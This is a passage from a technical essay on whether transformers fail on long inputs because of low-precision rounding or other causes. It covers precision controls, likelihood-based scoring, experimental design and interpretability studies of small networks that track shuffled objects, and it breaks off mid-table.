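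Two other details can increase the error. If the network rounds its attention weights before averaging, all n equal weights have the same error, so the errors don't cancel. The bfloat16 value closest to 1/600 is 0.2% too small, so 300 opening brackets in a string of 600 contribute 0.499, which is then stored as 0.498. Errors also accumulate over successive steps. A single bfloat16 rounding between 0.5 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.0011. Sixteen independent roundings would have a combined standard deviation of 0.0045, and the averaging formula would then give a 98% cutoff length of only about 48.

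When attention is spread evenly over n tokens, each weight is 1/n, and every weight rounds to zero once 1/n is less than half the smallest positive number in the format. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of bits therefore cannot spread its attention evenly over arbitrarily long inputs. With p bits in total, at most 2^(2^p) weights can be nonzero. They calculated that attention can be spread evenly over more than 10^40 tokens in bfloat16, about 10^8 in float16 and about 2,048 in an 8-bit format.

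Float16 does worse than bfloat16 here because it has fewer exponent bits, although it has more significant digits. Comparing the two formats can therefore indicate which kind of rounding is responsible. The cutoff length should be longer in float16 if proportions merge, and longer in bfloat16 if weights vanish. Merrill and Sabharwal also describe an impossibility proof for fixed precision that has no bearing on practice. It shows that finite-precision transformers cannot recognise strings of m a's followed by m b's, yet trained transformers have learned a harder version of the task. The proof applies only at lengths far beyond any that people use.

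### Representational collapse

The best-known attempt to attribute failures of large language models to rounding is *Transformers need glasses!* by Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024). They compared a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence after repeating its last token once more. They proved that the final vectors of the two sequences, from which the model predicts the next token, become arbitrarily close as n grows, because the extra token changes the attention weights by a total amount that shrinks towards zero. They call this representational collapse.

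The theorem assumes that all token vectors are bounded, that the influence of position fades to zero with distance, and that the last token is a repeat. The last condition is needed because each layer adds its result to the vector already at that position, which alone could keep the vectors of two different final tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of position may not strictly fade to zero with rotary position encodings, which many language models use. They support the assumption with simulations of a single untrained layer, in which the vectors converged under every type of position encoding they tried.

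Collapse by itself doesn't imply an error, since two vectors that differ by a millionth are still different in exact arithmetic. But once rounding makes the vectors identical, the model must give both sequences the same answer. If the task is to count the repeated token, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

The team measured this convergence in Google's open model Gemma 7B. They asked it how many ones were in a string of ones, asked again with one more added, and compared the two vectors in the last layer. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest the number format could represent. The difference shrank more slowly for strings of random digits ending in either one or two ones. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

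Fifty digits is far short of 256, but a variant of the merging calculation gives a number close to 50. If an attention head gives equal weight to c question tokens and m ones, and stores the proportion m/(m + c), then adding another one changes the proportion by c/((m + c)(m + c + 1)). This change falls as 1/m² once the ones dominate, because the extra token is then close to the average it joins. With c = 10 and m = 50, the change is 0.0027, which is less than the bfloat16 spacing of 0.0039. With random digits, ones remain a minority and the change falls only as 1/m, which fits the slower convergence. The match at 50 may still be partly luck, because a trained model doesn't weight all tokens equally and the team compared whole vectors rather than a single proportion.

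The wrong answers came from a different model, Gemini 1.5, then one of the leading language models. Barbero and colleagues gave it a string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did considerably better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit, and also when ones and zeros alternated.

Accuracy improved a lot when the team told the model that the answer was not necessarily a 1 and that it should check carefully. If the number format alone had erased the zero, extra words should not have brought it back. So either the zero was still available at 300 digits, or its survival depended on the prompt, and neither possibility fits a fixed limit set by the format. The collapse theorem also doesn't directly cover this task, because it compares two sequences that differ by one repeated token, whereas the rival sequence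 here would end in a different digit.

Barbero and colleagues explain the hint's effect by what they call over-squashing. They derive an upper bound on how strongly the final vector can depend on a given input token. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path that information can take from that token through the layers to the last position, then adds up the results for all the paths. An early token has many paths and the last token has one, which would explain why the first digit was easier. A hint changes the attention weights and so could strengthen the path from the zero.

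This account is plausible but weakly tested. An upper bound shows how large a token's influence could be, not how large it is, and the derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input. The team did find that rewording the prompt changed Gemini's performance, though Gemini eventually failed with both wordings they tried. A simpler explanation is also possible. The correct answer was always zero, and because the strings contained only ones and zeros, a hint that the answer may not be 1 favours zero whether or not the model has located the last digit. Giving the same hint with strings that end in 1 would test this.

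The counting results also fit rounding poorly. If neighbouring counts had merged, Gemini's answers should have been slightly off. Instead, when asked to add up about 100 or more ones, it answered "100" far more often than anything else. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the model was estimating rather than counting. Because "100" is so common in ordinary text, the answer looks like a learned heuristic, which no increase in precision would remove. There is therefore good evidence that representational collapse occurs in Gemma's internal vectors on repetitive input, but much weaker evidence that it causes Gemini's errors.

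### A limit that remains in exact arithmetic

Even without rounding, a single token can have little effect on the output when the input is long. Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing one symbol in an input of length n moves a transformer's output by at most a constant divided by n. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) lists the four conditions the proof relies on, none of which involves the number format. The attention weights come from an ordinary softmax, the parameters don't depend on n, the position vectors are bounded, and the remaining steps are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that they magnify any difference by no more than a fixed factor.

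A small difference in the output need not cause errors. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built by hand a two-layer transformer that solves the parity task at every length. It averages the input to get k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the string's length, then marks position k and checks whether that position is odd or even. For even n, the final logit is 2·tanh(c)/n² if k is odd and the negative of this if k is even, where c is a positive constant the designer chooses. The logit shrinks as n grows, but its sign is always right, and the network had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

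Its confidence, however, almost disappears. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the logit is 0.0000015 and the probability of the correct answer is 0.5000004. Cross-entropy, a score that penalises low probability on the correct answer, approaches 1 bit per string, the same as for guessing. As in the experiment by Zsámboki and colleagues, the top choice stays right while the probabilities get worse. Here this happens in near-exact arithmetic, so a worsening probability-based score is not by itself evidence of rounding.

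In a coarse format, this harmless loss of confidence can reduce accuracy. Bfloat16 can store the logit of 0.0000015, since its values are dense near zero, but it rounds the probability to exactly 0.5. A program that read the answer from the probability would start to get strings with an odd number of ones wrong at a length of about 14 in bfloat16, 40 in float16 and 3,600 in float32, even if every earlier step were exact. Reading the sign of the logit would avoid these errors.

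Layer normalisation can offset the 1/n limit. It rescales each vector to a standard spread by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak showed that with ε = 0 this restores even the smallest difference to full size, which makes the cross-entropy independent of length and arbitrarily low. In practice ε is always positive, and the bound applies again. With their value of ε = 10^(−5), layer normalisation can magnify a very small vector up to about 316 times, so a difference of 1/n could stay near full size for a few hundred tokens before shrinking again.

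Layer normalisation can't restore a difference that rounding has removed, because two identical vectors remain identical after rescaling. It also magnifies any rounding error in a small vector along with the signal. A network that magnifies the difference before storing it in a coarse format can therefore keep information that it would lose by storing it first.

Training adds another difficulty, unrelated to number formats. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report whether the first symbol of a string was a 1 and tested them on strings of length 1,000. Networks trained at length 10 were hardly better than chance. The shorter the training strings, the less weight the networks put on the first symbol of the test strings, so the other symbols could outweigh it. This effect is called attention dispersion. Multiplying the logits by log n gave perfect test accuracy for every training length.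 In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the same change raised a standard quality score from 11.4 to 12.4 for networks trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. We would not expect these gains if rounding were the cause, because the change does not alter the number format.

Longer inputs can also give later layers vectors of a size they did not encounter in training. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found that the variance of attention outputs falls with length even in leading models. Applying layer normalisation directly after attention reduced this shift but did not eliminate it, and made small networks markedly better at finding a maximum and looking up entries in longer inputs. A network with this shift could fail gradually in any number format.

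### Controls for precision

The most direct control is to rerun the same weights in a higher precision and check whether the cutoff length grows by the predicted factor. Values in float16 are spaced eight times more finely than in bfloat16. If rounding limits a stored proportion, whose neighbouring values lie 1/n apart, the cutoff length should become eight times as long. If the relevant difference falls as 1/n², as in the parity network, the cutoff length should grow only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the cause is instead attention dispersion or a read-out that never learned to be more precise, the cutoff length should not change. In float32 the factor for a stored proportion is 65,536, so rounding errors should disappear from the whole range of testable lengths.

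For this comparison, the weights must be numerically the same in both runs. Converting them from bfloat16 to float32 is exact, but converting from float32 to bfloat16 rounds them, and converting from bfloat16 to float16 may push very large or very small numbers out of range. Rounding the weights can itself do damage. Chiang and Cholak found that tiny changes to the parameter that computes k/n made the accuracy of their parity network vary greatly. LayerCast, a method from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is suitable here because it stores weights in 16 bits but performs every calculation in float32, which changes only the rounding that occurs while the model runs.

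Rounding makes results depend on the order of additions, so controlling the number format is not enough. In bfloat16, (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 gives the next value above 1 that the format can store, whereas (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The order may vary with the type and number of processors and with the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models in twelve combinations of these settings. They used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token and should in theory give the same text each time.

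For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a small set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve settings in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. A similar model that writes much shorter answers had a standard deviation of 1.71 points in bfloat16. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviations for all four models were between about 0.8 and 1.6 points. One model's accuracy on the competition problems varied more in float16 than in bfloat16.

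These experiments show that rounding scatters scores, but not that it lowers them as inputs get longer. Scatter of this size could still easily hide or imitate a modest shift in a degradation curve, particularly if an experimenter saves memory by using smaller batches for longer inputs, so that batch size changes with length. Keeping the hardware and batch size fixed removes this problem, and repeating the measurement under several fixed settings shows how much scatter remains.

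Changing the number format can alter a model's text without changing its abilities. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bfloat16 and float16 runs of the same language models, with settings that made repeated runs within each format identical. The text differed between formats for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. On programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same text in only 26.2% of cases, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result in 97.6%. Comparing degradation curves therefore requires a score for the answer, since the exact wording is too sensitive to the format.

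Du and colleagues also tested 100 mathematics prompts, 59 of which led to different texts. At the step where these texts diverged, the typical gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. In matched prompts whose texts agreed, the typical gap was 5.9. These results suggest recording the gap between the top two logits for each wrong answer on a degradation curve. Rounding in the final step can explain an error when the gap is tiny. It is a poor explanation for a wrong answer that leads by several logits, unless the error came from rounding in an earlier layer.

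Raising the precision of only part of a network is a less reliable control than running all of it in float32. When Du and colleagues recomputed the final logits in float32, the bfloat16 and float16 runs produced identical text on 63% of prompts. Extending float32 to some of the preceding layers reduced this to 44%. These figures measure agreement between two runs rather than accuracy, but they are a reason not to assume that more precision in more places always brings a network closer to its exact behaviour.

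Rounding error in position encodings needs a separate check. A rotary position encoding rotates vectors by an angle proportional to their position, so that position affects the logit between two tokens only through the distance between them. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) reports that bfloat16 undermines this property in long-context training, and it redesigns attention to limit the damage. If a program stored the positions themselves in bfloat16, it would round position 1,001 to 1,000, and beyond position 32,768 only every 256th position would have its own value. Computing the encoding in float32 while leaving the rest of the network in bfloat16 would show how much of a decline comes from this step.

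Adding noise of known size is another way to test the averaging hypothesis. If the network already has noise with standard deviation σ and the experimenter adds independent noise with standard deviation s at the same place, the total is √(σ² + s²). With σ = 0.001, the 98% cutoff length for exact counting by averaging is 215. Adding s = 0.001 should lower it to 152, and s = 0.003 to 68. The value of s at which the cutoff length starts to fall noticeably is an estimate of σ. If the estimate is close to 0.0011, the size of one bfloat16 rounding, the number format is a credible cause. If it is ten times larger, some other source of noise dominates and higher precision should hardly help. An exact counter whose totals lie a full unit apart would barely respond to noise this small at any length, so the experiment also helps separate counting from averaging. The experimenter must know where the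 network stores the quantity and on what scale.

### When higher precision changes nothing

If the degradation curve stays the same when the test is rerun entirely in float32, rounding during the test didn't cause the decline. Rounding during training could still have affected the curve. A network that stores a proportion in bfloat16 during training gains little from a read-out that can separate 0.501 from 0.5, because bfloat16 usually rounds both to the same value before they reach it. Training may therefore settle on a coarse threshold, which the network keeps when it runs in float32. The weights may also have lost digits that converting to float32 can't restore.

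Training precision may also affect how a model responds to the control. Du and colleagues' float32 correction improved agreement between formats by up to 36 percentage points in one model but not at all in others. They hypothesize that numerical stability during training explains the difference.

To test whether training precision set the limit, an experimenter can train pairs of networks, one in bfloat16 and one in float32, with the same data and initial weights, and test both in float32. If the float32-trained networks stay accurate to greater lengths, low precision affected what the bfloat16-trained networks learned. The comparison needs several pairs because training runs with different random starts can produce different algorithms, as happened with the sorting networks. If the curves match across pairs, the decline more probably comes from dispersion, a coarse read-out that did not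 raise the loss at the training lengths, or an algorithm other than averaging.

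## How is a test chosen and scored so that it separates two hypotheses?

After deriving a curve from each hypothesis and controlling for precision, an experimenter still has to decide which lengths to test and how much a given result should count. The scoring needs explaining first, because a good test length is one where the result is likely to count for a lot.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis. According to the law of likelihood, a result is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) states this law in order to criticise it. On many accounts, the ratio of the two likelihoods also measures the strength of the evidence. A low likelihood alone does not count against a hypothesis, since any particular sequence of 200 right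 and wrong answers is improbable under almost every hypothesis.

It is convenient to take the natural logarithm of the ratio, because the logarithms from independent trials add up. The unit is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 4.6 nats correspond to odds of about 99 to 1. If one hypothesis predicts an accuracy of p and its rival predicts q, then k correct answers in n trials give a log-likelihood ratio of

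k ln(p/q) + (n − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a flat hypothesis predicts 99% accuracy at lengths 64 and 256, while a declining hypothesis predicts 97% at 64 and 70% at 256. In the table, positive values, in nats, favour the flat hypothesis.

| | Length 64 | Length 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (flat, declining) | 99%, 97% | 99%, 70% |
| Evidence from one correct answer | +0.020 | +0.347 |
| Evidence from one wrong answer | −1.099 | −3.401 |
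| Expected evidence per trial if the flat hypothesis is true | +0.009 | +0.309 |
| Expected evidence per trial if the declining hypothesis is true | −0.013 | −0.778 |
| Approximate number of trials to reach 99 to 1 if the flat hypothesis is true | 500 | 15 |

The expected evidence from one trial is the Kullback–Leibler information, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where p is the accuracy predicted by the true hypothesis and q is the accuracy predicted by the other. If the flat hypothesis is true, the expected evidence from a trial at length 256 is more than 33 times that from a trial at length 64.

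If the network then answers 196 of 200 strings correctly at length 256, the log-likelihood ratio is 196 × 0.347 − 4 × 3.401, or about 54 nats in favour of the flat hypothesis. The same score at length 64 would give −0.4 nats, which is almost no evidence either way, because 98% lies midway between the two predictions.

The test at length 64 is fragile as well as weak, so running it on thousands of strings, though easy, would not make it reliable. At that length, the evidence favors the flat hypothesis only if accuracy is above 98.2%. If a cause outside both hypotheses spoils an extra 1% of the answers, a network that fits the flat hypothesis scores 98%, and a larger sample only strengthens the evidence for the wrong hypothesis. At length 256, the threshold is 90.8%, so the same disturbance does not change which hypothesis the evidence favors.

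A score of 54 nats in one experiment may also not mean the same as 54 nats in another. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that Ian Hacking, the philosopher behind the law of likelihood, came to doubt that the likelihood ratio has a constant meaning across applications. The paper argues that calibration can solve this problem. The problem matters less here because both hypotheses are compared on the same data.

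### When a good fit is weak evidence

A score of 98% at length 64 fits the flat and declining hypotheses equally well, but an experimenter who tested only the flat one might report a good fit. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) criticised psychologists for treating good fits as support for theories with free parameters, which researchers adjust to match the data. They argue that a reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule them out, and whether those outcomes were ever likely.

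If the read-out noise σ is a free parameter, the averaging formula can match almost any accuracy at a single length, so a perfect match there is no evidence for the averaging hypothesis. Experimenters can test the hypothesis only by measuring accuracy at several lengths, because it predicts a fixed ratio between the cutoff lengths for different accuracy levels.

Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory that had rested mainly on good fits. Critics offered six examples, including Kepler's work in astronomy. Roberts and Pashler accepted Kepler's work as good practice in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, because it was clear how the data could have contradicted him. They therefore object to fits that any plausible result would have produced, not to fitting itself.

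A likelihood ratio can account for a hypothesis's flexibility if the experimenter decides before measuring how probable each result is under that hypothesis. For example, under a very flexible hypothesis, every accuracy from 0 to 100% might be equally probable at length 256. Each possible number of correct answers out of 200 then has a probability of 1/201, or 0.5%. Under the flat hypothesis, the probability of exactly 196 correct answers is 9%, so that result favours the flat hypothesis by 18 to 1. If the experimenter could instead set the flexible hypothesis's prediction to the observed 98% after measuring, it would beat the flat hypothesis by 0.8 nats, and a prediction fitted to the data in this way can never score worse than one fixed in advance.

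### Why perfect performance needs a lapse rate

An exact counting procedure never makes a mistake, so the hypothesis that a network uses one naturally predicts 100% accuracy. That prediction gives any error a probability of zero, so a single error makes the log-likelihood minus infinity, no matter how many other answers are correct. If the network answers 199 of 200 strings correctly, the hypothesis scores infinitely worse than one that predicts 70% accuracy.

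Researchers who study human perception have the same problem, because people sometimes blink or press the wrong button. They plot the share of correct responses against the strength of a stimulus, which gives a curve much like a degradation curve run backwards. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

Here F describes the mechanism of interest, γ is the score from guessing, and λ is the lapse rate, a small rate of errors unrelated to the stimulus. In one example with six blocks of trials, the observer has answered all 49 trials at the highest intensity correctly, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. With λ fixed at zero, this one answer cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. With λ free to vary slightly, the slope is 1.062 and the estimated lapse rate is 1.4%.

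A network may mishandle a few strings at every length for reasons unrelated to the mechanism in question. A lapse rate of 1% accounts for this by lowering the flat hypothesis's predicted accuracy from 100% to 99%. The exact rate matters little as long as it is small. If the network gets 196 of 200 strings right at length 256, lapse rates from 0.1% to 2% give between 47 and 55 nats in favour of the flat hypothesis.

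The experimenter has to choose the lapse rate before seeing the results. Suppose the network gets only 150 of 200 strings right at length 256. With a lapse rate of 1%, the flat hypothesis scores 118 nats below the declining one. But someone defending the flat hypothesis could raise the lapse rate to 25% after seeing the results, and it would then score 1.2 nats above the declining one. They could make a similar adjustment for any result, so the test could no longer count against the flat hypothesis.

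Wichmann and Hill allow the lapse rate λ to vary only between 0 and 0.06, reasoning that a higher rate usually means something went wrong with the experiment. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting such curves, data contain almost no information about the lapse rate unless they include trials where performance should be near its ceiling. For a network, those trials are new strings of the lengths used in training, where both hypotheses predict success. An experimenter can estimate the lapse rate from these trials and fix it at that value for both hypotheses before testing longer strings.

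### Choosing where to test

In the example, length 256 is clearly the better choice. The best lengths are harder to guess when there are several hypotheses or when parameters can adjust. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a study in which Balietti and colleagues (2018) asked experts in economics and behavioural science to set two features of an economic game so that competing models would disagree as much as possible. The experts' design was more expensive and less informative than one computed by an algorithm.

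Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, developed a formal method for research that seeks the mechanism behind a phenomenon, as opposed to research that only needs to predict its output. The experimenter gives each of k hypotheses a probability pᵢ and updates these after each observation. Uncertainty about which one is true is measured by the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

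which is highest when all hypotheses are equally probable and zero when one is certain. The best next test is the one with the largest expected fall in entropy. Because this fall was difficult to calculate, Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on it:

D = sum over all pairs i, j of pᵢpⱼ[I(i, j) + I(j, i)]

I(i, j) is the expected evidence for hypothesis i over j from one trial when i is true. D is larger for tests that separate pairs of hypotheses, with the most weight on pairs in which both are still probable. If the flat and declining hypotheses start out equally probable, D is 0.272 at length 256 and 0.006 at length 64. The expected fall in entropy, which is easy to compute for right-or-wrong answers, is 0.098 nats at length 256 and 0.003 nats at length 64. D is a loose upper bound on this fall, but it ranks the two lengths correctly.

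In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) thought it strange to maximise D, since it is an upper bound. They also warned that D may favour tests that yield much information about hypotheses that earlier data have nearly excluded. They compared the method with one by Herman Chernoff, which assumes that the currently most likely hypothesis is true and picks tests to separate it from the rival that is hardest to rule out. Chernoff's method has strong guarantees when each observation takes very few resources, but it can choose poor tests early on, when the leading hypothesis is often false.

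Their simulations involved finding the one coin in a set whose chance of landing heads differed from the rest. In one setting with three coins, Chernoff's method needed 201 tosses on average, Box and Hill's 140, and a modified version of Chernoff's 115. In another setting, where the two original methods coincide, the odd coin landed heads 45% of the time and the others 50%. Either method needed about 1,500 tosses with three coins and 6,100 with twelve, while tossing coins at random needed 2,700 and 24,200. So the advantage of choosing each toss over tossing at random grew with the number of hypotheses.

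Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a different criterion in 1975, T-optimality, for rivals with free parameters. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2014), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, state it in general form. For a finite set of lengths it becomes

T = min over θ of Σ wᵢ[η₁(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ)]²

The experimenter assumes the first hypothesis is true and writes η₁(xᵢ) for the accuracy it predicts at length xᵢ. The experimenter then adjusts the rival hypothesis's parameters θ to match those predictions as closely as possible. T is the average squared gap that remains, weighted by the share of trials wᵢ at each length xᵢ, and the best design makes T as large as possible.

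For example, suppose the first hypothesis is exact counting by averaging with σ = 0.001, and the rival is a chain of steps with an unknown error rate ε. At any single length, some value of ε matches the averaging prediction exactly, so T is zero. If half the strings have length 215, where averaging predicts 98% accuracy, and the other half have length 430, the best-fitting chain differs from the averaging prediction by 6.8 percentage points (the square root of T). The difference grows to 10.8 points if the second length is 1,000, but is only 7.5 points if it is 3,000, because both hypotheses then predict low accuracy. The longest input is not always the best test.

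Memory researchers have worked on nearly the same problem. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* reproduces a simulation by Cavagnaro and colleagues that chose delays to distinguish two accounts of forgetting. The share of words that people recall falls as a power of the delay in one account and exponentially in the other. Averaging and chains differ in much the same way at large lengths.

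T also shows when no choice of lengths can separate two hypotheses. If exact counting is the true hypothesis and σ can take any value under averaging, then averaging with a small enough σ also predicts a nearly flat curve over the tested lengths. T is then practically zero for every design unless the experimenter sets a lower limit on σ.

Dette and colleagues note that the best design depends on the parameter values assumed for the first hypothesis, and may be poor if those are wrong. Their Bayesian version averages T over a range of plausible values. The squared gap also suits measurements with normally distributed errors better than right-or-wrong answers. In the earlier example, length 256 is 210 times as useful as length 64 by the squared gap, but 33 times as useful by expected evidence. Both measures rank the lengths the same way here, but expected evidence is safer to use for accuracies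 near 100%.

Both methods can choose the kind of string as well as its length. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes maximum differentiation, which looks for pairs of stimuli that change one model's response as much as possible while holding the other's constant. The bracket strings in the opening section follow the same principle, because their final total stays at 2 as their length changes.

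### When the true mechanism is not a candidate

Neither criterion can reveal a mechanism that the experimenter did not list. Box and Hill's probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed hypotheses, so one of them may approach certainty even if all are false. For example, suppose the network answers 180 of 200 strings correctly at length 256. The log-likelihood ratio favours the declining hypothesis by 5.6 nats, or about 280 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the declining one now has a probability of 99.6%.

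But it predicted about 140 correct answers, and the observed 180 is more than six standard deviations higher. The flat hypothesis predicted 198, and 180 is almost thirteen standard deviations lower. The sensible conclusion is that both hypotheses are wrong, at least with the assumptions used to derive their predictions.

The remedy is to check each hypothesis against the data separately, as well as to compare them. *Model Verification and the Likelihood Principle* (Fletcher, 2013) notes that likelihood reasoning assumes a model that fits the data well enough, and that statistical tests can check this assumption. *Discrimination and Criticism of Single-Response Models* (Henson, Box and Stewart, 1996) gives formulas for both the adequacy and the probability of rival models. In the original example, the flat hypothesis passes this check with 196 correct answers, because it gives a 14% chance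 of a score that low or lower.

### Which assumption failed?

A hypothesis that fails such a check may still be true, because its prediction also relied on auxiliary assumptions. This is known as the Duhem–Quine problem. As the philosopher Gillies explains, if a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

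Even an apparently decisive experiment relies on assumptions beyond what was observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describe an optical experiment that seemed to decide whether light consists of waves or particles. The experimenter saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Any further conclusion, including one about the speed of light in water, required additional assumptions. Similarly, a degradation curve only shows how often a network's answers matched the expected ones.

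Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, recasts the problem in terms of probability, asking how much a bad result counts against the hypothesis and how much against the assumption. Suppose accuracy collapses at length 256, and that this is practically impossible if the network counts exactly and training covered every position, but equally probable if the network averages, if training missed some positions, or both. If there is a 10% chance that training missed some positions, the collapse favours averaging over counting by at most 10 to 1. Testing a million more strings does not raise this limit, because the results add no information about the training. Lowering the chance that training missed some positions to 0.1% raises the limit to 1,000 to 1.

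The 54 nats from the earlier example also depend on assumptions. Averaging with σ = 0.0019 predicts about 70% accuracy on exact counting at length 256, so 196 correct answers would decisively refute it. With σ = 0.0005, averaging predicts almost 100% accuracy before accounting for lapses, and the same result would be no evidence against it.

The usual reply to the problem is to test the assumption separately. When Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's theory, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that no further planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found Neptune in 1846, which confirmed the new assumption independently of the orbit it was meant to explain. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) argue in *Duhem's problem revisited* that scientists can assign blame after a failed prediction because they have additional information of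 this kind about the system under test. The logical gap remains, since the separate test has assumptions of its own, but these may be much more secure.

For networks, the precision controls and added noise described earlier can test assumptions about σ. Most of the other assumptions can be tested with long strings on which both hypotheses predict success. For example, one string could have 520 opening and 480 closing brackets, arranged so that the running total never exceeds 40. Averaging with a limit of 0.005 and exact counting should both classify it as unequal, and both should classify 500 pairs of the form "()" as equal. If the network fails on such strings, the cause is something other than the difference between averaging and counting, perhaps untrained position vectors.

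When a prediction fails, it is too easy to blame an assumption that hasn't been tested separately. The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* gives the example of people who do worse at a game after drinking coffee. A defender of the theory that coffee makes people alert can reply that the game is a bad measure of alertness. That may be true, but the defender could say the same after any bad result.

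### A procedure for testing

Before measuring anything, the experimenter writes down each hypothesis, the assumptions needed to derive its curve, and the accuracy it predicts at each length. If a parameter is uncertain, they record a range of values and a weight for each. They also fix in advance the lapse rate, how test strings are drawn, the number of strings per length, and the score at which each hypothesis would count as inadequate.

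The experimenter next simulates answers from each hypothesis and scores them as if they were real, a check that *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* calls critical. In the example, the wrong hypothesis would score better about one time in seven with 200 strings at length 64, but less than one time in fifty with just 20 strings at length 256. If the planned test can't identify which hypothesis produced the simulated answers, the experimenter can change the design before running it.

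The experimenter runs the control strings next, because a failure there makes the main result hard to interpret, and then tests the chosen lengths, adds up the log-likelihood ratios and checks whether each hypothesis is adequate. Any explanation the experimenter thinks of after seeing the curve needs to be tested on new strings, preferably of new lengths.

The experimenter should repeat the whole procedure on networks trained from several seeds, the numbers that determine the random initial weights and usually the order of the training data. As the sorting networks showed, different seeds can lead to different algorithms. If half the networks score 99% at length 256 and the other half score 41%, the average is the 70% that the declining hypothesis predicts, although no single network behaves that way. The experimenter should score each network separately and publish one curve per seed.

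The number of seeds also limits what the experiment can show about training in general. Testing one network on two hundred strings may settle how that network behaves, but not how other training runs would turn out. Even if ten out of ten networks have flat curves, up to 26% of training runs could still produce something else, at 95% confidence.

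## Did the predictions hold in small networks whose algorithms were also examined from inside?

In two studies of small transformers, researchers measured degradation curves and also examined the networks' internals, so we can compare each curve with separate evidence about the algorithm. In one study, networks learned to keep track of shuffled objects, and the other is the sorting study by Gatmiry and colleagues. In both, training produced two kinds of network that did equally well at the training lengths, even when the runs differed only in the random initial weights or the order of the data. The two kinds share an architecture, a number format and a training range, so any difference between their curves must come from what they learned.

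### Four ways to track shuffled objects

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of three or five objects as they were rearranged. Each token stood for one rearrangement, or permutation, and after each token the model had to output the current order. Three objects have 6 possible orders and five have 120. For each version of the task, the team generated a million random sequences of 100 permutations and trained on 90% of them. Their main model was Pythia-160M, a 12-layer open language model already trained on ordinary text.

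A model could solve this task in at least four ways. An example of the task has the objects A, B and C and four steps: swap the last two, move the last to the front, swap the first two, and swap the last two again.

The sequential algorithm applies the steps in order, one per layer. The row changes from ABC to ACB, BAC, ABC and finally ACB.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring steps before applying them. The first two steps together swap the first two objects in any row, and the last two together move the first object to the end. Applying these two results in order turns ABC into BAC and then into ACB, the same answer as before. Because the algorithm merges steps in pairs, each layer doubles the number of steps that one position summarises.

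The parity-associative algorithm finds the answer in two parts. Every permutation is odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Moving the last of three objects to the front takes two swaps, so the example has three odd steps and one even step, and the final order must be odd. That leaves only ACB, BAC and CBA. To find the parity, a network counts the odd steps and checks whether the count is odd, which takes a fixed number of layers. It then merges steps in pairs to find which of the remaining orders is correct.

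The parallel algorithm finds the complete answer in a fixed number of layers. For three objects, it needs the parity and a count of rotations that returns to zero after three. A rotation counts backwards if an odd number of swaps came before it. Complexity theorists expect that no such algorithm exists for five objects, because tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in its complexity class, and they believe such problems need more layers for longer inputs.

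Li and colleagues worked out what results activation patching and probes should give for each algorithm. To patch, they changed the first step of a sequence so that the final order also changed, and ran the model on the changed sequence. Then, at one layer, they replaced the internal values at every position up to a chosen point with those from the original run. This restores the original answer only if the replaced positions include the one that holds the first step's effect at that layer. Repeating this at every layer shows how far the effect has moved. They also trained probes at each layer to read the current order and its parity.

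| Algorithm | Longest sequence that 12 layers can handle | Patching: where the first step's effect moves | Probing: share of the 100 orders that a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 13 steps | One position further per layer | Grows by one order per layer, to 13% |
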